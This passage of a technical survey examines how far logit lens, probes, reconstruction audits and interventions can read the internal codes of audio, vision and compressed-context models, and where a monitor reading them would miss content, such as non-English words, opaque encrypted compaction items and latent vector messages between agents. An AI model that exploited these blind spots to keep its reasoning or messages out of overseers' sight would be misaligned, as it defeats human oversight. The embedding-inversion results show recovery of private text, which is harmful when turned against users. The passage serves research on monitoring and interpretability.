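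The language model's internal vectors are continuous, so all three researchers' methods (the logit lens, a version of LatentLens and linear probes) could search them for the word being spoken. They counted a word as found if it was among the top ten candidates at any position within the word and at any layer. The results for their main model, which started from the text model Llama 3.2 3B, were:

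| Recordings | Logit lens | LatentLens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthesised prompts | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| Natural speech from seven collections | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |

Some common words would turn up by chance across so many positions and layers, so the researchers ran the same search for unrelated words of similar frequency. On natural speech, LatentLens found these 6.3% of the time and the probe 8.2%, so chance explains only a small part of the results. The results also depend heavily on which positions the researchers searched. On the synthesised prompts, the logit lens found 33.9% of words when they searched only the last position of each word. A monitor would have to search every position in a word, and would usually find the word at only one or two of them.

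The readings also contain errors that resemble mishearings. In one case, the spoken word "lime" appeared inside the model as "line". Longer words sometimes formed in stages, with "Pakistan" first appearing as "pack" and "kingdom" as "king".

A bigger problem for a monitor is that the model's predictions of what comes next appear in the same layers as its transcription. For a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens produced "London", which was not in the recording. Sternberg and colleagues did not find that the current word consistently appeared in earlier layers than the prediction, so a monitor could not separate the two by depth.

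### Changing the sound while keeping the question

When a model chooses between written answers, a correct reading may not depend on the recording. For example, "music" may rank high in the logit lens for almost any clip because it is a common word. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, controlled for this by keeping the question and the four answers identical and changing only the waveform, using the real clip, a different clip from the same category, or silence.

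They studied Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model with 48 language-model layers, on 140 clips of speech and other sounds. They recorded the best rank that each answer's first word fragment reached in the logit lens at the audio positions, and took the answer with the best rank as the reading. The written answers could not influence these positions, because the question comes after the audio and the model processes its input from left to right. The control removes the tendency of some answers to rank well whatever the sound.

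The table shows how often the reading matched the correct answer, with equal weight for each answer position, so that chance is 25%:

| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

In the early layers, readings from the real clips score well above chance, but readings from silence score almost as high. Without the silence control, someone could have mistaken the real clips' score for evidence that the model had understood the sound. In the middle layers, the real clips score 18.2 percentage points higher than silence. Part of this gap may arise because silence produced fewer audio positions, which gave fewer chances of a good rank. The different clips produced nearly as many positions as the real ones, and the real clips' advantage over them is 7.8 points in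 the middle layers (p = 0.015) and 22.6 points in the late layers.

In a vocabulary of 152,064, the median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 with the real clip, 5,040 with a different clip and 26,241 with silence. The control therefore shows that the readings depend on the audio, but a person reading the top ten words would usually not find the answer, and picking it out of four candidates requires already having the candidates.

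Some clips are far easier to read. In one about a president who had to resign, the logit lens ranked "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring positions, along with "scandal" and "Nixon", although the model's own transcript of the clip was garbled. The researchers chose this clip as their best example, and someone may have said those words in the recording even though the transcript failed. The researchers also searched ten hand-picked clips for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella". These appeared among the top results in 0.12% of the places they checked, compared with 1–34% for the correct concept.

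### What a nearest word leaves out

A fluent word can match its vector only weakly. At layer 16 of two of the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the image vectors' best cosine similarities clustered at 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. At a cosine of 0.4, the word's direction accounts for 0.4² = 16% of the vector's squared length. The other 84% lies in directions that the word does not describe, and may contain a lot of important information or none. Showing the similarity beside each word would at least warn people about the weakest matches.

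Some of the words are only associated with what is in the clip. For a recording of a rolling skateboard, Fan, Li and colleagues found the Chinese word for skiing in several layers, although it never ranked first. They also found that 38.5% of the top words they read were Chinese, even though all the clips and questions were in English. An English keyword filter would therefore have missed the Chinese word for "president" in the Nixon clip.

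Properties without a convenient noun seldom appear. Of the words that LatentLens found in images, 45–50% were nouns, 3–6% were colours, and less than 1% each were shapes and textures. The stored phrases mostly name objects, which may explain part of this. Different phrases might reveal more textures, but no collection of phrases can name the exact angle of a road or the curve of a speaker's pitch.

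A model's layers can retain information about pitch that the logit lens doesn't show as words. Billa's linear probes explained 31% of the variation in pitch at layer 31 of Ultravox and 48% in Qwen2-Audio, but the logit lens on the same layers produced fragments of transcript. Tone is easier to read when there is a word for it. Fan, Li and colleagues found "frustration" at the audio positions for a sarcastic voice, but not when the model received its own written description of the clip. However, they looked for such cases among clips that the model had answered correctly from sound and wrongly from the description, so it is unknown how often these readings occur in ordinary use.

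Position is harder to read. Krojer and colleagues trained a version of the CLIP and OLMo model to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. The readable share fell from 72.3% to 38.1%, and the words that still fit were a few generic ones such as "upper" and "background". The frozen encoder supplied the same vectors as before, but the loss no longer depended on describing objects. LatentLens works well on captioning models partly because captions require the connector to pass on content that words can name.

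Reading one patch at a time can also miss information held elsewhere. Fan and colleagues showed LLaVA a green digit 9 that fitted inside a single patch. Reading that patch gave no word related to green at any layer, yet the model correctly answered "green". It still answered "green" after they recoloured the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the colour around the digit, so even a perfect reading of the digit's patch would not have explained the answer. Checking whether the decoder uses a readable property requires a separate test.

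### Models that learn words and images together

Most of these results come from language models that were trained on text before anyone connected an encoder, so the connector could be trained to match an existing format. When developers train everything together from random weights, the word vectors and the code for images or sound develop at the same time, and the code may settle into a different format.

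The rotation argument suggests that training would constrain the format at least partly. If someone rotated only the image vectors, the language model would have to undo the rotation at image positions but not at word positions, using the same layers for both. Sharing layers may therefore favour a common format, but it does not require the vector for a picture of a dog to lie near the vector for the word "dog".

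Sternberg and colleagues provide some evidence from two models that began with random weights. Using the logit lens, they could identify the current word for 5.8% of spoken words in the model trained on separate speech and text, and 2.2% in the one also trained on mixed sentences. A model that started from Llama and trained on the same mixture as the second reached 48.8%. This comparison is not a full test of joint training, because the speech encoder came from elsewhere and stayed fixed. The models that began with random weights also processed at most 1.3 billion tokens (20,000 steps of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens), which is very little for learning a language from scratch.

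Starting from a text model did not guarantee readability either. The share was 3.8% for a Llama-based model trained on speech and text without mixed sentences, and 2.7% for one whose training data was five-sixths mixed sentences. The researchers used only the logit lens for these comparisons, so a probe or LatentLens might have found more.

Tuning a pretrained language model along with the connector seems less harmful. When Krojer and colleagues unfroze OLMo while training it with CLIP on captions, the readable share rose by 5.5 percentage points. They leave natively multimodal models to future work. LatentLens could run on such a model without changes, since it needs only the model's own vectors for text. If few words fit, researchers would still need labelled probes to tell whether the code lacked the content or held it in a form unlike the model's text.

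## Recovering the input from the code

A short list of nearest words doesn't show how much else a vector contains. A reconstruction audit tests this more directly. Researchers freeze the encoder, collect many inputs x with their codes z, and train a new decoder R to produce x from z. They run R on the codes of inputs it wasn't trained on and compare its output with the originals. If R reproduces a long letter word for word, the code almost certainly contained the letter.

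An independently trained R shows what an outsider can recover from the code. The system's own decoder often can't show this, because it may produce only captions or steering commands, or it may rebuild the input using a format that it developed together with the encoder. R usually rebuilds the raw input, although researchers also use reconstruction to score written descriptions of a code.

### What success and failure show

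R's output is evidence about the code only where R could not have produced it without the code. If a letter begins "Dear Sir or", R will write "Madam" next whatever the code contains. As with a probe, if R fails to recover some information, the code may still contain it. Even a convincing reconstruction can get an important detail wrong. "Take 500 mg twice a day" differs from "Take 50 mg twice a day" by one character, so most similarity measures would rate the two as nearly identical.

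Information theory makes the comparison precise. Let H(X) be the uncertainty about the input before anyone sees the code, and H(X | Z) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Let L be R's average loss in bits, which is the mean of −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability R gives to the correct input. L cannot be smaller than H(X | Z), so

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) ≥ H(X) − L

For a string of ten random letters, each upper or lower case, H(X) is 10 × log₂ 52 ≈ 57 bits. If R's loss is 20 bits, the code contains at least 37 bits about the string. For ordinary correspondence and reports, H(X) is unknown, but researchers can estimate it by training a second reader that doesn't see the code and measuring its loss. If that reader predicts text poorly, the estimate is too high and the code looks more informative than it is.

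### Gist tokens and in-context autoencoders

Compressed context is a good test case for these audits. The input is text, so recovery is easy to score, and the code often replaces the original completely.

Gist tokens, which Mu and colleagues proposed in 2023, compress a document inside the language model itself. Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, describe the process:

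1. The system inserts special gist tokens between the document and the question.
2. A mask lets the gist tokens draw information from the document, but the question and answer can draw it only from the gist tokens.
3. The model processes the document, and the system keeps the internal activations at the gist positions and discards the rest.
4. The model answers the question from those activations.

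One network acts as the encoder while processing the document and as the decoder while answering questions. Training penalises only wrong answers, so the activations don't have to resemble words or preserve information that isn't needed to answer the questions.

Petrov and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 2B in this way on six datasets and compared it with versions given the whole document or no document. The version without a document still answered some questions from common sense, so its score is a baseline for guessing. On instructions averaging 20 tokens, compressing ten tokens into one barely hurt performance. On English exam passages (about 350 tokens) and fairy tales (about 3,500), gisting did little better than having no document, even with as many gist tokens as document tokens, when simply copying the document's activations would have been enough. A much simpler method, which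 averages the activations of neighbouring tokens, made about half as many errors as gisting on three of the datasets.

The gist tokens had enough room for the document, but the model did not learn to use that room well. Petrov and colleagues suggest this is partly because the same weights have to learn both to copy the document and to answer questions. Their scores alone can't show whether the activations lost the document or the model failed to use what the activations contained. A separate reader could help distinguish the two.

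An in-context autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct its input. A language model processes the document followed by a few learned memory tokens, and the vectors at those positions become the code. A decoder, typically a frozen copy of the language model, receives only the code and must reproduce the document word for word. Developers then tune the system to answer questions. The reconstruction loss pushes the encoder to keep exact wording. It also gives developers a first check on what the code retains, although this check uses the same decoder the encoder was trained with.

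### How much a vector can hold

A code with few tokens can still store a lot of information. A vector of 1,280 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 bits. In a vocabulary of about 129,000 entries, one text token takes log₂ 129,000 ≈ 17 bits, so a page of 1,000 text tokens takes at most 17,000 bits. In principle, a single vector could therefore contain the whole page exactly, and 64 such vectors can hold 1.3 million bits, or 77 times the page's maximum.

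Developers still call this compression because the language model also turns every text token into a vector, so replacing 1,000 vectors with 64 saves computation and memory. The 64 vectors take more bits to store than the original list of token numbers.

Quantised codes have a much tighter limit. One index into a codebook of 1,024 entries holds 10 bits, fewer than one text token needs. Sixty-four indices hold 640 bits, enough for at most 37 arbitrary text tokens.

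Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, turn such limits into a minimum error rate. If a compressed memory holds B bits, and an answer has H bits of uncertainty and N possible values, then the probability of a wrong answer is at least

(H − B − 1) / log₂ N

For a random 40-bit key and a 10-bit code, this gives a lower bound on the error rate of (40 − 10 − 1)/40 = 72.5%. The bound is loose, since the true error rate would be almost 100%, but it holds for every possible reader. A failed reconstruction shows only that the particular reader tested could not recover the key.

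Real networks can recover far less of the input than the code has room to store. Li (2026), in *ReconSpan*, trained a text encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the text from the last token to the first. The encoder turned each passage into one vector of 1,024 numbers, which can hold 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number. The decoder rebuilt 70% of 8-token passages exactly, but only 45.2% of 16-token passages and 2.2% of 32-token passages. Even at 17 bits per token, a 32-token passage takes only 544 bits, about 3% of the vector's capacity.

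Ordinary text also takes far fewer than 17 bits per token if the decoder can predict it. On human-written continuations in Li's study, an outside language model had a perplexity of 11.95, or log₂ 11.95 ≈ 3.6 bits per token. A decoder that predicted the text equally well would need about 3,600 bits from the code to rebuild a 1,000-token page, and its own predictions could supply the rest.

### A page of text in 64 image vectors

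DeepSeek-OCR tests how few image vectors a model needs to reproduce a page of text. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, propose storing old parts of a conversation as pictures of text, because a picture can take fewer tokens. For a page 1,024 pixels square, the system works as follows:

1. The first part of the encoder cuts the picture into patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 vectors, and processes them mostly within small windows.
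2. A compressor reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256.
3. The second part, which started as a CLIP encoder, combines information from across the page.
4. A language model receives the 256 vectors and writes out the text.

If the system first shrinks the page to 512 pixels square, the same steps leave 64 vectors. DeepSeek's researchers trained the encoder with a small language model, then froze the encoder's earlier parts and trained its CLIP part again together with the final decoder.

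The test used 100 English pages. With 64 vectors per page, the system reproduced pages of 600–700 text tokens with 96.5% precision, at an average of 10.5 text tokens per vector. Precision fell to 59.1% on pages of 1,200–1,300 tokens, although there were only four of those. With 100 vectors per page, precision was 98.5% on the shorter pages and 87.1% on the longer ones.

These scores suggest that 64 vectors can contain most of a page, but the decoder is a language model and can fill in words that it can't see. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this by making the text harder to guess. They replaced key words with absurd ones, shuffled the letters in 10% of the words, or replaced the whole text with random strings of letters. The table shows average precision in percent:

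| Text on the page | 64 vectors | 100 vectors | 256 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd key words | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Shuffled letters in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The widely quoted drop from about 90% to 20% compares ordinary text with random letters at the smallest size. When the text lost its meaning but kept most of its words intact, the drop was 11 points at that size and less than one point with 256 vectors.

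Some of the errors would matter to a monitor. DeepSeek-OCR turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast", and corrected the misspelling "ayreadl" to "already". A person who saw only the output could not tell that the page contained anything odd.

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from the language model's guesses. The scores don't support a conclusion this strong, because no language model could write out a particular page without any information about it. Suppose the code narrows each word down to four candidates, and the context usually shows which one is right. The decoder would then reproduce most ordinary text but only about 25% of random words, even though the code supplied about 15 of the 17 bits needed to identify each word.

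Random letters are also harder to see. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so a page of 5,000 characters has about 52 pixels per character, or roughly 7 × 7. Some letters may become illegible before they reach the encoder, and Wei and colleagues suggest blurring as one reason for the lower scores on long pages. The encoder was also trained on real documents, so it may represent random strings unusually badly.

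Still, language knowledge makes a large difference. PaddleOCR-v5, an older type of system that recognises characters in a separate step, lost only 4.9 points on the random text, scoring 89.5%. DeepSeek-OCR's score on ordinary pages therefore shows that the code and the decoder's knowledge are together enough to produce the text, but not that the code alone determines every word.

### A control for guessing

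Auditors can separate the code's contribution from the reader's prior knowledge by scoring the reader with and without the code, on both ordinary and unguessable text. On ordinary text, the difference between the two scores shows how much the code adds to that knowledge. On unguessable text, a reader without the code should recover almost nothing, so any success must come from the code.

Auditors can measure performance without the code by training a second reader that never receives one. Giving the original reader the code of a different document takes less compute, but the wrong code may mislead it. Its score can then fall below what it would get by guessing, which makes the correct code seem more useful than it is.

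Whole pages of random letters are unlike anything in the encoder's training data. A fairer test would use ordinary documents with only the names, dates, amounts and account numbers replaced by random ones. The documents would still look normal, and the auditor could score only the details that the reader can't infer.

### Separately trained readers

Li tested how much language models could learn from ReconSpan's codes without using its own decoder. ReconSpan divides a text into stretches by starting at the end and reconstructing backwards until the decoder makes a mistake. It keeps one vector for that stretch and repeats the process from there. Li then trained Llama 3 8B to continue texts from these vectors. As a control, Li gave it vectors from a different text. The results, in percent, were:

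| Test | Correct vectors | Another text's vectors | Original text | Text rebuilt by ReconSpan's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a news item's topic from four | 74.3 | 24.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Supply a passage's missing last word | 10.0 | 5.5 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| Answer questions about ten documents | 17.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 |

The reader identified topics as well as a model with the full text, but recovered very little exact detail. This loss wasn't apparent from its writing, since its continuations had a perplexity of 11.78 under the outside language model, close to the 11.95 for human continuations.

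The low scores don't show that the details were missing. When Li trained the reader further on the last-word task without changing the vectors, its score doubled to 20.1%, compared with 6.2% for the control. On the questions about ten documents, further training raised the score to 30.0%, compared with 23.0% for the control, but that difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical confidence.

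The rebuilt text scored much higher, but the comparison is flawed because Li encoded each stretch separately to rebuild it, while the reader's vectors also reflected everything earlier in the text. Stronger evidence comes from how ReconSpan chooses its stretches. The decoder correctly predicted almost every token in them from the same vector that the reader received. It also had the true later tokens as hints, so it may have guessed some of those tokens, but a good part of the wording was probably in the vectors in a form that the new reader had not learned to use.

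### Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

Many search systems store each passage of text as a single vector, called an embedding. Developers usually train the encoders without a decoder that rebuilds the text. Some companies keep only the vectors and assume that nobody can recover the wording from them.

Elaasar and Lopes tested this with texts of 60–80 characters in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). They exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The figures were 31.6% and 18.5% for Mistral's embedding model, and 14.8% and 11.1% for GTR-base, an older open model. They trained each reader only once, so the ranking may not hold for other methods.

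A reader would almost never guess a specific 70-character sentence by chance, so exact matches show that the vectors contained a lot of information about the wording. The health figure may partly reflect repetitive phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of", which a reader can fill in. Inexact reconstructions were usually still close in meaning. On ordinary prose, the average similarity score was above 87 out of 100 for all three models. But Elaasar and Lopes did not separately measure whether the readers recovered names and numbers, so the score doesn't show whether the most sensitive details survived.

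A person's name in a reconstruction may also come from the embedding model's training data, so an auditor should not assume that it was in the document. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, removed names and places from sentences that the embedding model had seen in training, then tested whether a reader of the resulting vector still favoured the original names over plausible substitutes. They report that the vectors do reveal information from the training data. They also scored the reader without the vector, to check that the names did not come from the reader's own knowledge.

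A code with one vector per token usually reveals more of the input than a single vector does. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 10-token texts from the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They recovered 97.5% of 200 texts exactly in their most thorough setting. Most of their errors were in common function words, and they recovered content words almost perfectly. A reader that relied mainly on guessing would probably do better on function words than on content words.

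Their work also lets an auditor check the recovered text without the original, by encoding it again and comparing the new code with the old one. In the GPT-2 tests, the accumulated difference was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct texts than for incorrect ones. If the two codes are identical, the decoder cannot distinguish the recovered text from the original, even if the texts differ. A close match is less reassuring, because a jointly trained decoder may respond to tiny differences, as CycleGAN's did to the faint patterns in its maps.

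### OpenAI's encrypted compaction item

Some commercial systems compress context into a form that their customers can't inspect. OpenAI's compaction feature shortens a conversation once it exceeds a token limit chosen by the developer. The server returns an encrypted block, the compaction item, which carries important earlier state and reasoning into later requests. OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the reference page for a command that compacts on request, the result contains all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. xAI has a similar feature and, in *Advanced API Usage*, tells developers not to parse or modify the encrypted content.

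Neither OpenAI's guide nor its reference page states whether the item contains text or vectors, but several details suggest text. The guide calls the output a summary and says that automatic compaction stores tool definitions in the item. The example on the reference page counts 438 output tokens, as one would expect if a model had written a summary. ExOpenAI, a third-party client library, also labels the field an encrypted summary.

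An earlier version of the documentation is less clear evidence that the item contains text. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a passage from it saying that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding". The phrase could refer to internal vectors or loosely describe a summary.

Encryption and an unreadable code are different obstacles. Encryption would hide both an English summary and vectors, but anyone with the key can decrypt the item and recover its exact contents. If it contains an English summary, people and automated monitors at OpenAI could then read it. If it contains vectors, they would still need a reader to interpret the decrypted rows of numbers. Anyone can access the vectors inside an open model, but they may not understand them.

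Customers can't decrypt the item, but they can test what the model can recover from it. One developer in the forum thread asked about information that was no longer in the visible conversation, and reported that the answer was completely accurate. A more careful test would be to put a random number in a tool's output, compact the conversation, and ask the model for the number with and without the item. The number should not appear in a user message, because OpenAI keeps those unchanged. If the model answers correctly only when the item is present, the item contained the number, but a wrong answer would not show that the number was missing from it.

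## Testing which parts of the code the decoder uses

A code can contain information that the decoder ignores, as the examples of accent and tone of voice showed. Neither reconstruction nor readers such as the logit lens can reveal this. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that a probe can recover a property from a code even if changing that property doesn't change the distribution of the output.

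Researchers have to change the code and run the decoder again to test which parts of the code it uses. They usually train a probe first, because this takes little compute and helps them choose what to change.

### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the frozen encoder and store each code z with its label. A linear probe computes softmax(Wz + b), and training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. They then score the probe on codes it wasn't trained on. A stronger probe has one or more extra layers between the code and the prediction.

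Those layers can compute things that the decoder never computes. Given the speed v from the driving example, a flexible network could learn to predict whether v rounds to an even number. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a code that preserves the whole input.

Their control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied ELMo, a text encoder from 2018, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

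A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

The same idea works for speech codes. In this invented example, probes predict which of four equally common accents a speaker has, and every speaker has recordings in both the training and test sets. In the control task, each speaker gets one of four labels at random.

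| Probe (invented figures) | Real accent | Random label per speaker | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88% | 45% | 43 points |
| Large network | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

The large network looks better on accents, but it may have recognised the individual speakers and memorised their accents. Testing it on new speakers would show whether it had learned anything more general.

A control task has to preserve the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would help a model that answers directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still scored higher than this control, by an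 average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the code contains nothing about the random tags, but a word's identity determines its random tag, and the code usually contains the word's identity.

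### Replacing, removing and exchanging

The simplest intervention replaces the whole code:

1. Run the encoder on recordings A and B and store both codes.
2. Give the decoder A's code and a question, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Give it B's code and the same question, and record the probabilities again.
4. Measure the difference, for example as the share of answers that changed or the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

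If the output changes, the decoder uses something that differs between the codes. Two ordinary recordings differ in words, voice and background noise, so researchers need pairs that differ in as little as possible, such as recordings of one speaker saying the same sentence in two tones.

A second method removes one direction from the code. If w is a direction of length 1 that a linear probe associates with a property, removal gives

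z′ = z − (w · z)w

In the rotated driving code from earlier, speed is (a + b)/√2, so w is (1/√2, 1/√2). At 20 m/s with 30 metres to go, the code is (−7.07, 35.36). Removing the component along w gives (−21.21, 21.21), which sets the speed to zero, so the decoder has to divide 30 by zero. If researchers instead set the speed to an average of 12 m/s, the time left is 2.5 seconds and the car doesn't brake. The result of a removal test therefore depends on what replaces the removed property.

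The third method exchanges one property and holds the rest fixed. In the form that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the new code is

ẑ = A⁻¹((I − P)Az₁ + PAz₂)

The map A separates the properties, P selects the one to replace, z₁ is the code to change, and z₂ supplies the new value. In the driving example, A undoes the rotation. Suppose z₁ encodes 20 m/s and 30 metres, and z₂ encodes 5 m/s and 15 metres. Replacing the speed in z₁ gives 5 m/s and 30 metres, or (−17.68, 24.75) after rotating back. The time left rises from 1.5 to 6 seconds, and the car stops braking. Replacing the first raw coordinate instead would have changed nothing, because it is −7.07 in both codes.

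Researchers usually don't know A, so a method called distributed alignment search trains it until the exchanges produce the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. This has the same problem as using a strong probe. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues, who argue that a sufficiently powerful non-linear A can, under certain assumptions, fit any such hypothesis to a network.

### Codes the decoder has never received

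An intervention can produce a code that no real input would produce, as happened with the zero speed. Grant and colleagues give an example in which all natural codes lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. They also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three moved the codes away from their natural distribution.

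An unnatural code is sometimes harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the code by a matrix W and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v doesn't change the layer's result. In other cases, the unnatural code activates a path through the network that natural inputs never use. The output may then change just as the hypothesis predicts, but through a mechanism that the network doesn't use in normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice.

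Comparing each changed code with natural ones gives some protection. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, computes

D = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ))

where μ is the average natural code and Σ describes how its coordinates vary together. By default it flags codes with D above 2. That is sensible for one or two numbers, but for a bell-curve distribution over 1,000 numbers, a typical natural code already has a D of about √1,000 ≈ 32. Auditors should therefore set the threshold from natural codes of the same size.

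### Removing pitch and text from a speech model

Billa ran removal tests on Ultravox, deleting directions at nine layers of the language model at once so that untouched layers couldn't restore the information. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Removed | Directions | News topics | Film reviews | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Text | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
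| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.7 | 53.2 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |

Removing the text directions did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so Billa concludes that the model needs its internal text. However, guessing would score about 50% on the film reviews, so a score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers. The test shows that the model needs these directions to function, but not that the transcript determines its answers.

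Billa could read pitch and energy from every probed layer, yet removing them lowered emotion accuracy by only 3.1 points. Billa takes this as evidence that Ultravox barely uses them. Removing two random directions as a control would have made this easier to judge, since removing 159 random directions lowered accuracy on the same task by 21.9 points. Removing pitch and energy hurt performance more on news topics, which shouldn't depend on them. Billa suggests that the synthetic voices in that test may have inflated the effect.

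Removal tests can also miss information that the probe doesn't detect. When Billa removed the directions that a character-by-character probe had found, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on film reviews fell to zero, but Ultravox still scored 63.8%. The same type of probe had recovered very little text from Ultravox, so it couldn't identify much to remove.

The layer where a property is easiest to read may be the wrong place to intervene. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that a conversation partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8 of a language model, but changing it there had no effect. Changes began to affect the answers near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 base conversations. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) edited vision language models along the directions that a probe used to read the correct comparison between images. For exact copies of unfamiliar shapes, amplifying this signal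 at one layer left the answer unchanged, so a weak signal alone does not explain the failure.

### Where a speech model loses the sound

In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for where audio language models lose information about emotion, background sounds and music. They connected five frozen encoders, one at a time, to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. Two encoders came from Whisper, a speech recogniser, and three from neural audio codecs. They trained only the connector, using transcripts, sound captions and emotion labels.

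The codec encoders did worse than Whisper's on both emotion and sound captions, though they should have done better if Whisper's encoders had discarded the missing information. Jo and colleagues then trained linear probes at fifteen points, from the encoder to the last layer of the language model, and compared the probes with the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

The widest gap was 83 points. Probes on the two Whisper encoders identified musical instruments with 90% and 97% accuracy, while the complete models answered 8% and 14% of the questions correctly. That comparison doesn't show where the problem arises, because it skips everything between the encoder and the answer. The next table compares probes on the language model's last layer with its answers, in percent, for the smaller Whisper encoder:

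| Task | Probe on last layer | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech | 56.5 | 79.5 |
| Spoken digits | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| Coughs, sighs and similar sounds | 80.3 | 43.9 |
| City sounds | 74.5 | 26.0 |
| Music genre | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| Musical instrument | 67.7 | 5.6 |

Information about music reached the last layer, but the answers were no better than chance. For emotion, the answers were more accurate than the probe, so a probe's score is not an upper limit on what a decoder can use. The emotion figure is less certain than the others because the same model answered only 53% correctly in the study's main comparison. Jo and colleagues report no control task for their probes.

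They also asked the same questions with the audio removed. Having the audio raised accuracy by 27 to 74 points for emotion, digits and vocal sounds, but for music it made little difference or lowered accuracy. This is direct evidence that the decoder used the code for some tasks and not for others.

A probe can be more accurate than the model's answers simply because the model's scores are biased toward one answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always picks the same answer, although the correct one can be worked out from its scores. For instance, a recording of a flute might score 5 for "flute" and 1 for "organ", while a recording of an organ scores 5 for "flute" and 4 for "organ". The model would always answer "flute", but subtracting 2.5 from the "flute" score would make both answers correct. Jo and colleagues tried such a correction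 with the larger Whisper encoder, and accuracy on instruments rose only from 14.7% to 16.7%.

Jo and colleagues then retrained only the rows of the output matrix that produce the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 numbers, and froze everything else. Instrument accuracy rose to 59.7%, nearly the same as a linear probe on the same layer (59.6%). Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. They conclude that the failure occurs in the final step, when the internal state is converted to an answer letter.

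The experiment shows only that the information was available in a simple form and that the original output rows did not turn it into correct answers. Each retrained row computes a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, as a linear probe does, so similar scores are to be expected. If "A" means "bass" in every question, the new row for "A" can just detect bass. The original model has to match the sound to the written options before the last layer, and it may have failed at that step.

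### Sending the wrong message

Some systems let one language model pass internal vectors to another instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested whether the content of such messages matters in LatentMAS, a system in which a sending agent passes its stored internal states to the agent that writes the final answer. The agents ran on Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B.

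For each question, the receiver got the sender's real message, a message of similar length about another question in the same test, a message it had generated itself with the same amount of computation, or no message. Everything else stayed fixed. The total effect of communication is then a sum:

(real − none) = (other question − none) + (real − other question)

The first term on the right is the effect of receiving a message of the usual kind about the wrong question. The second is the advantage of having the right content. The table gives both in percentage points of accuracy:

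| Test and model | Total effect | Message about another question | Advantage of the right content |
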